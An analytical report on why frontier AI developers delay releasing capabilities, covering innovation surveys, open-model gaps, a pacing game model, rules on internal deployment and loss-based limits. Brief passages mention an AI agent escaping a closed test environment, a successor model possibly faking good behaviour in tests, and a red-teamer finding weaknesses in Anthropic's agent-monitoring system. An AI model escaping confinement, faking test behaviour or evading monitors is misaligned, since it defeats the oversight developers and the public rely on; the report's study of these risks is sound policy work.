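A capability's usefulness to its owner predicts the length of the delay less well than the theory suggests. Gilead had no use for TAF except to sell it, and GCHQ made little use of public-key encryption, yet both withheld them for more than a decade. Mythos was very useful to its owner, but a model of its class went on sale within four months.

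Firms that already sold an older product delayed selling the new one, but not announcing it. Google announced LaMDA at once and Gilead named TAF within about two years, but customers waited much longer to get either. When the law required disclosure, only the body named in the law benefited. The FDA, for example, knew about failed antidepressant trials that doctors never saw.

Two cases do not fit the pattern. IBM tried to win customers by announcing copper wiring before it could deliver it, even though its lead depended on know-how it wanted to keep to itself. Anthropic had a close rival and needed revenue but still withheld Mythos. Its main motive was safety, which none of the seven conditions covers.

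### Surveys of how firms protect inventions

Two large surveys asked American research managers how they keep competitors from copying their work. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) asked 650 managers in 130 lines of business to rate each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) asked 1,478 laboratories in 1994 for what share of their recent innovations each method had worked. One of the methods, *lead time*, is the advantage of reaching the market first.

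| Method | 1983 survey, products | 1983 survey, processes | 1994 survey, products | 1994 survey, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |

In the earlier survey, managers trusted secrecy more to protect manufacturing processes than products. Levin and colleagues explained that a firm wants customers to see and buy a new product, and anyone who buys it can examine it. That fits the chip makers, who sold their products quickly and guarded their factories. A frontier model sold over the internet is more like a factory process, because customers can use it without getting the model itself to examine.

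By 1994 secrecy had become far more important for products too. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered, and found that secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of them in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. The surveys used different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. Cohen and colleagues did not know why secrecy had risen, but suggested that fiercer technological competition might explain it, because a firm can increase secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can lengthen its lead. One manager they interviewed said secrecy "is cheap". If they are right, competition led firms both to release products faster and to keep more secrets. The result may not hold in other countries, though, since Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

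Firms in newer surveys still rate secrecy above patents. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) studied a nationally representative sample of American firms from 2008 to 2015, which on average rated patents below trade secrets, trademarks and copyrights. But most firms invent little, so this average is weak evidence about inventive firms. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) reported that the 1.4% of firms that obtain patents account for 87% of research spending.

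NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, avoids part of that problem by covering only companies that spent at least $50,000 on research. Its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* gives the share of these companies that rated each type of protection "very important" in 2022. The table compares those figures with the 1994 results for products. The industry definitions match only roughly, and the 1994 survey covered manufacturers alone.

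| Industry | 1994: secrecy | 1994: patents | 1994: lead time | 2022: trade secrets | 2022: patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 54% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 59% |
| Semiconductors | 60% | 27% | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Aerospace | 55% | 33% | 58% | 61% | 32% |
| Software publishing | – | – | – | 45% | 16% |
| All industries surveyed | 51% | 35% | 53% | 46% | 28% |

In the 1983 survey, drug companies rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, and theirs was the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers thought patents worked better than every alternative. That strong protection let Gilead wait. Many patented inventions never become products. An analysis cited by NCSES found evidence of commercialisation for 21.5% of patents linked to the Defense Department and a federal small-business research programme.

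None of these surveys measured how long firms held anything back. *Appropriability and the timing of innovation* (Dechenaux, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2003) came closer by studying when firms commercialised inventions licensed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Firms were slower to reach the market where lead time gave good protection, and faster where they could gain an advantage by learning. A firm confident of its head start can apparently risk waiting. But lead time may also protect best where development is slow anyway, so firms' decisions to wait may explain only part of the difference. An AI developer that learns from its customers' use of a model has a reason to sell early, but one that learns more from its own staff's use lacks that reason.

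### Inventors who could have kept quiet

Inventors' choices may differ from what managers report in surveys. Since late November 2000, the US patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it grants the patent. Inventors who seek no foreign protection can ask to keep their applications secret until the grant. Applications filed in 2001 took about 38 months on average to be granted, so that request added roughly 20 months of secrecy.

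About half of the successful applications filed from then until the end of 2005 had foreign counterparts, so their inventors could not ask for secrecy. Only about 15% of the inventors who had the choice asked for it. The share was about 19% in computers and communications and 7% in drugs and medical instruments. Congress had created the option largely to protect small inventors, but small American inventors used it about as often as large American companies did (16.9% against 16.4%). Small inventors had chosen secrecy for one of their 198 most-cited patents.

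American companies paid to renew for a second term 86% of the patents they had kept secret, compared with 76% of those they had let the patent office publish early. Firms don't usually pay to renew worthless patents, so this suggests that large companies hid the more valuable ones.

Everyone in this sample had already applied for a patent and so accepted that the method would become public if the application succeeded. People who most want secrecy don't apply. In the 1994 survey, 24% of laboratories gave the information a patent would disclose as their main reason for not patenting an invention. The 85% who chose early publication therefore show that disclosure does little harm once a patent application is in place. This finding has little bearing on an AI developer that protects its training methods by never describing them.

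### How close AI rivals are

The cases suggest that how close a rival is matters, and for AI this gap has been estimated. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, while a *closed* model stays on its developer's computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The gap was around three months in October 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings.

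Leading closed developers are much closer to each other. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. If 8 points corresponds to four months, this 2-point spread corresponds to about one month, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the spread.

The gap is wider in hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on separate hacking tasks, and from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's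 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened.

All these estimates compare released models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Leaving out such models can make rivals look closer than they are. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight developer finishes and releases an equally capable one in September, the measured gap is four months but the real gap is eight. If the leader had waited until September to release, the measured gap would have been zero and the real gap still eight months, so a leader that becomes more secretive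 appears to be losing its lead.

### How far the cases support prediction

Even if each of the seven conditions could only be present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and thirteen cases can cover at most 13 of them. The conditions also occur together. For example, the owners of the stealth aircraft and the encryption secrets didn't need sales and also worked under government secrecy, so those cases can't show which condition mattered more.

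The clearest finding, that owners who need sales don't hold back for long, also rests on only four cases. If 30% of such owners kept finished products off the market for years, a random sample of four would still include none of them 24% of the time (0.7⁴). These four weren't chosen at random, and the cases most likely to contradict the finding are secrets that never came out. Better data may not exist, since a UK government review called the empirical evidence on trade secrecy weak.

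Comparisons within one company are more convincing because its managers, lawyers and habits stay roughly the same. OpenAI published a proof but withheld the model that found it. Anthropic published attacks on encryption schemes that nobody used but withheld an attack on encryption that protects the internet. These comparisons can help predict which advances a company will withhold longer, but not for how many months.

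### Frontier AI in late 2026

An AI model can be a consumer product, a hacking tool and a research assistant at once, and its developer has different reasons to release each ability. The table shows whether each condition favours release or delay.

| Condition | Consumer products | Hacking ability | AI research ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of rivals | Leaders about level: release | Leaders months apart at most: release | Probably close, but hard to observe: unclear |
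| Need for sales income | High: release | Partial, because a developer can block hacking and sell the rest: unclear | Low, because a developer can sell a weaker model: delay |
| Value for own use | Low: release | Moderate: unclear | Very high: delay |
| What customers gain | Answers they can use for distillation: some delay | Working attacks: delay | Help in catching up: delay |
| Threat to an older product | Low: release | Low: release | Low: release |
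| Chance of rediscovery | High: release | High: release | High, but rivals may also keep quiet: unclear |
| Legal duty | US testing before release is voluntary: little effect | Government may restrict sales: delay | Investors must hear of it if shares are public: little effect on release |

For consumer products, the conditions that mattered most in the cases favour release. Delays will probably last weeks or a few months, mostly to allow further training and safety work.

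Companies will probably disclose new hacking abilities roughly as happened with Mythos, with an announcement within weeks, early access for selected defenders, and general sale some months later with safeguards. Withholding these abilities helps only for a limited time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

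The case for expecting a long delay is strongest for research ability, because a firm can profit from it without selling it. Rivals will probably develop similar abilities, but they would have the same reason to keep them private. GCHQ lost its secret, public-key cryptography, because the academics who rediscovered it wanted to publish. When Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026, neither published its method.

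## When a delay matters for oversight of frontier AI

If companies keep their best research models in-house, how much oversight suffers depends on how far those models get ahead of the ones outsiders can test. A three-month delay can hide more when progress is fast than a year's delay does when progress is slow.

### Why the same delay now hides more

METR tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its older estimate, as *METR Time Horizons* recounts, was that time horizons doubled every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The gap between a developer's newest model and the newest one on sale is then:

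gap = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay before release | Gap if time horizons double every 7 months | Gap if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

Suppose the best model on sale can handle ten-hour tasks, and its developer is already using one that is six months newer. The unreleased model would handle 18-hour tasks at the older pace of progress and 32-hour tasks at the recent pace. To keep the gap between the two models as small as it would have been at the older pace, the developer would now have to release the newer one within about three months.

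The formula assumes that unreleased models follow the public trend. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and a model with three times the time horizon isn't three times as dangerous. The pace may also change. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning* (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. Progress had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, the rate the post described.

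Outsiders don't work faster when AI development speeds up. A government still needs months to design a test, hire people who can run it and decide what to do about the result.

### Two firms that would both rather slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms could do this without a government making them.

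In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster can happen only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety. It could then strike at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster, a firm's profits rise with its own capability (at rate α) and fall with its rival's (at rate β). The firm discounts future profits at rate r. *Pacing* means both firms develop at speed g, staying level with safety, and *racing* means both develop at full speed.

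This example uses g = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and r = 0.3. These values are illustrative and are not Fudenberg and Koh's. The chance of disaster per unit of time, λ, is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1 and are discounted at 0.3, so each firm's future is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its starting rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2, but the risk of disaster acts like extra discounting, so the future is worth 1 ÷ (0.1 + λ) times the starting rate. When λ is 0.15, this equals 4, so both firms would rather pace.

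Each firm is still tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between the time a firm develops a capability and the time it deploys it. Rivals can't see the capability until then. A cheating firm can race for L units of time before its rival notices and starts racing too. By then the cheat has a permanent lead of half of L, because it has been moving at speed 1 while the rival moved at 0.5. With the numbers above, cheating is worth:

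(1 − e^(−λL)) ÷ λ + e^(−λL) ÷ (0.1 + λ)

The first term is what the cheat earns before its rival finds out. Its profits grow at 0.3 during that time, which cancels the discounting, so only the risk of disaster reduces their value. The second term is what it earns once both firms are racing. With λ at 0.15, cheating is worth 4 if there is no delay, 4.7 if the delay is 2 and 5.2 if it is 4. Pacing is worth 5, so once the delay exceeds about 3.1, neither firm can trust the other to pace, even though both would be better off if they did.

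| Chance of disaster per unit of time (λ) | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5 | 5.6 | None |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5.0 | None |
| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Any |

Fear of disaster holds the firms back, so pacing can withstand less hidden progress when the danger is smaller. At a danger of 0.10 or below, the firms gain nothing by pacing. At 0.20 or above, hidden progress no longer undermines pacing, because even a firm that cheated and was never caught would earn at most 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Secrecy undermines pacing between these levels, where the danger is large enough for both firms to want restraint but too small to make either one hold back regardless of its rival.

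In this model, prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every length of delay, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so even if each can see everything the other does. The model has only two firms, which know exactly where the safety threshold lies and can't choose how long to hide a capability. Its units of time don't correspond to weeks or months, so the figure of 3.1 doesn't show how long a real developer could safely wait to disclose.

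Fudenberg and Koh's least realistic assumption is that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner deploys it. Anthropic's staff use unreleased models to build new ones, which makes secret racing more profitable than this assumption implies. Those models can also do harm inside the company, which makes racing less attractive to a firm that understands the risk. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

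In Ding's model of safety warnings, a laboratory may withhold a warning because it could prompt its rival to speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to the safe pace because they expect their rivals to speed up if they don't. News of a rival's progress can therefore start a race or prevent one, depending on whether the firms already have an understanding to go slowly.

### Whether to release models sooner

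One way to shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model is to release AI models faster, because the delay ends at deployment. AI Futures Notes took a similar position in late June 2026, when a government order had taken Fable 5 off the market. It warned against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its development and internal use.

The post considers a company that uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, with the first model shaping the successor's goals. If the first model has bad goals, or serves the aims of a few people at the company, the post argues that a safety check on the successor just before its release comes too late. A very capable successor might fake good behaviour in tests, and its usefulness would create pressure to release it anyway. Meanwhile, the public has had less time to notice how fast AI is improving, and outside safety researchers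 have had only weaker models to study. The post proposes that once a model can nearly automate AI research, companies release it to the public before using it for research.

One reply is that release also puts the model in the hands of criminals. The post accepted that holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk in the short term. It argued that the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, and that delay would probably do harm in the longer run, because gradual release teaches people how models get misused and gives more defenders access to them. According to the post, attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a developer can block dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders. That is harder in hacking, where defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

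Another objection to early release is that it helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or distill it. The post called this plausibly the biggest drawback of early release, since it would bring dangerous models sooner and leave the leader less room for caution. The post guessed that the benefits outweigh this drawback but estimated neither. A developer can reduce the harm by blocking customers from using the model for frontier AI research, which the post noted Anthropic had begun to try.

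The point about timing is sound, but its importance depends on how much of the research the internal model does by itself. METR judged that this was still limited in the most important parts of training. The recommendation is less convincing for Mythos. According to the post, Anthropic should have released it soon after training, but the safeguards against hacking requests did not exist yet.

Disclosure could provide some of the benefits the post attributes to release. A developer can announce a model and let evaluators test it while keeping it off the market, which shortens the first and fourth delays but not the second. The post counters that people learn what a model can really do only when many of them use it. That is true of surprising uses, but for a known danger such as hacking, a few skilled testers with full access probably learn more than millions of customers using a version with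 safeguards.

### What governments learn about unreleased models

AI Futures Notes also criticized laws for adding duties at release while leaving internal use mostly unregulated. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far this is true of the main American and European rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before making a new frontier model available to outsiders. It also covers internal use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also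 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve managing such risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has almost the same provisions on internal use as SB 53. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, requires them to register with the state's Department of Financial Services, and lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

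In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice explains how the companies that sign it will meet them. Under the Code, a company must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if it never sells the model. Regulators see the company's general safety framework, but it has to give them a detailed report on a particular model, with test results, only when it places that model on the market.

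Kwon and Casper nonetheless read the Act as covering much internal use. It applies when someone puts an AI system into service for their "own use". Its exemption for scientific research covers only systems built solely for that purpose, which would not include a coding assistant that helps develop a commercial product. One of the Act's explanatory notes treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If regulators adopt that reading, which nobody has yet tested, a company might have to give them a detailed report on a model that it uses only internally.

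The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. The voluntary framework that the June executive order called for is tied to the 30 days before a release, so that period would never start for a developer that plans no release, as with Anthropic's Model 2. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

| Rule | What officials learn about an unreleased model | What limits it |
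|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | No underlying test data; no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | Applies only to models with a link to New York; no independent check |
| Illinois's law | Audits begin in 2028 | Once a year |
| EU Code of Practice | General safety framework; serious incidents | Detailed model report tied to placing the model on the market |
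| US voluntary framework | Whatever companies show before a release | No release, no trigger; terms not public |

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these rules share to varying degrees. The first is unclear coverage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the amount of computing, or how much the company depends on the results.

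A second uncertainty about which models SB 53 covers has emerged since Kwon and Casper wrote. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that in training. SB 53 counts later stages of training together with the original run, so some of those models may still exceed the threshold, but outsiders can't calculate the totals. If a model's total is below the threshold, the duty to summarise its internal risks doesn't apply. The EU's threshold, above which a model counts as a systemic risk by default, is ten times lower.

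The second weakness is that the rules are designed for a stable product. A company can keep training an internal model on its own code, connect it to more tools and give it more permissions without ever launching a new version. Suppose it assesses a model in January and changes it a little every day through February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company has no duty to update its assessment if it judged each change too small to matter. The quarterly summary would then cover the changes only in outline. At the recent pace measured by METR, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in a quarter, as much as they did in six months at the older pace. They would grow tenfold between yearly audits.

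The third weakness is the most basic, because regulators often can't ask about a model unless they already know it exists. Internal models don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that products on the market do. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with a federal bill introduced in September 2025, which would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first need to know which developers to ask. The RAISE Act's register partly solves this, but it lists companies rather than their models. Trial registration is useful in medicine because anyone can see that a particular result is missing, which a list of companies doesn't allow.

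Other industries show that governments can get earlier access without exposing trade secrets. Drug companies submit trial plans to the FDA before testing starts, and American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors. Kwon and Casper suggest that AI rules could take effect when a model does work that its developer relies on, or when it gains access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls the activity. These conditions match the danger well, but officials would depend on the company to report that they had been met. A threshold based on the total computing a company uses to run a model would be easier to check but would match the danger less closely.

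### Which facts to report, and to whom

The quarterly summaries are only as useful as the questions they answer. Charnock and three co-authors proposed a set of questions in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They include how an internal model scores on tests of AI research, how long it works without human direction, which uses the company forbids and who has access. Recognising that companies won't answer everything at once, the proposal gives priority to four:

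- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees them
- how far internal models exceed public ones in relevant areas, such as a jump in hacking ability
- which safety measures apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the system that trains frontier models a human expert reviews, and how

A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The second question is the most relevant to the argument about hidden progress. To answer it, the company would have to disclose the size of the gap but not how it achieved it.

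Some answers would still help rivals. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power from customers to internal research, competitors might conclude that its models had become very good at research, and speed up their own programmes. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish outlines and give the details confidentially to regulators or outside evaluators. Ding's results on private channels support this.

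As the proposal acknowledges, a regulator without access to a company's models and the systems around them can't tell whether its confidential reports are accurate, so the company could understate its risks. According to the proposal, companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record would count against them later. That argument is strongest when someone eventually discovers the deception. If a model never leaves the company, the person most likely to reveal it is an employee, so SB 53's whistleblower protections matter more than their place in the law suggests.

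Evaluators who work inside a company can check much more than those outside it. In May 2026, METR published the first risk assessment to cover internal models at several companies, for which it had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR employee, David Rein, also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. He found several weaknesses that no written report from Anthropic would have revealed, because the company didn't know about them.

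Anthropic plans to make such access routine. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and track key figures. Anthropic also published initial figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

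The promise is voluntary, and an evaluator with access may still not be free to publish what it finds. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's key evidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an evaluator deters cheating only if rivals hear the result. If it found a company racing and told only that company's managers, or a regulator sworn to secrecy, the temptation to cheat would not change. The evaluator would need the right to publish at least whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace. METR's terms with Anthropic came close to this, because METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

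### A common measure of capability

An agreement on pace also needs a way to measure it. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the correct word after that a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity over the two words is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so it was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and measure it after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

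Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. To start, he published OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards, including one for an unreleased model from November. He openly conceded, as few companies have, that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the urgency of shared safety standards outweighed that.

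Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In September, OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents got out of a closed test environment, and it said the pause had made it lose ground to competitors. The proposal did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

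Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, the figures go back to the first Claude model in 2023 and include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on a general index of capabilities. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have missed that advance.

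Here, one company's disclosure prompted a close rival to disclose within 12 days. In Kocourek's model of a patent race, the second firm would have stayed silent. The second company may have responded differently because both had publicly endorsed a slowdown, so each had something to gain from showing that it would trade information. This is a single exchange, and neither company revealed its training methods.

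Loss is useful for oversight because, as Kaplan notes, it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining is over. A company could therefore publish the figure months before it finished the later training and safety work that usually precede a launch, when outsiders would otherwise know nothing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator affiliated with METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than the number of arithmetic operations alone, because companies' recent gains seem to come largely from using computing power more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude also supports this view.

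Kaplan supports sharing such data but objects to basing limits on loss alone. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, where 8 points corresponded to about four months in early 2026, a limit on loss would have missed about 11 months of progress.

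Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure, for instance by choosing test text that is unusually easy for their model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica adds a concern from Anthropic's reply that developers could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

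These are good reasons not to use loss as the only limit, but weaker reasons not to publish it. A company that reported both its loss and its scores on tests of finished internal models would be harder to misread, because the scores would reflect progress from reinforcement learning. Lorica would also track how much of the work of building new models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, since loss and capability scores don't measure either of these.

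The gaming problem depends partly on who runs the test. An evaluator inside the company could measure the raw model's loss on text the company had never seen, then publish the result without revealing anything about how the model was made. To compare companies, evaluators would have to use the same hidden text at each one, and no company has yet agreed to that.
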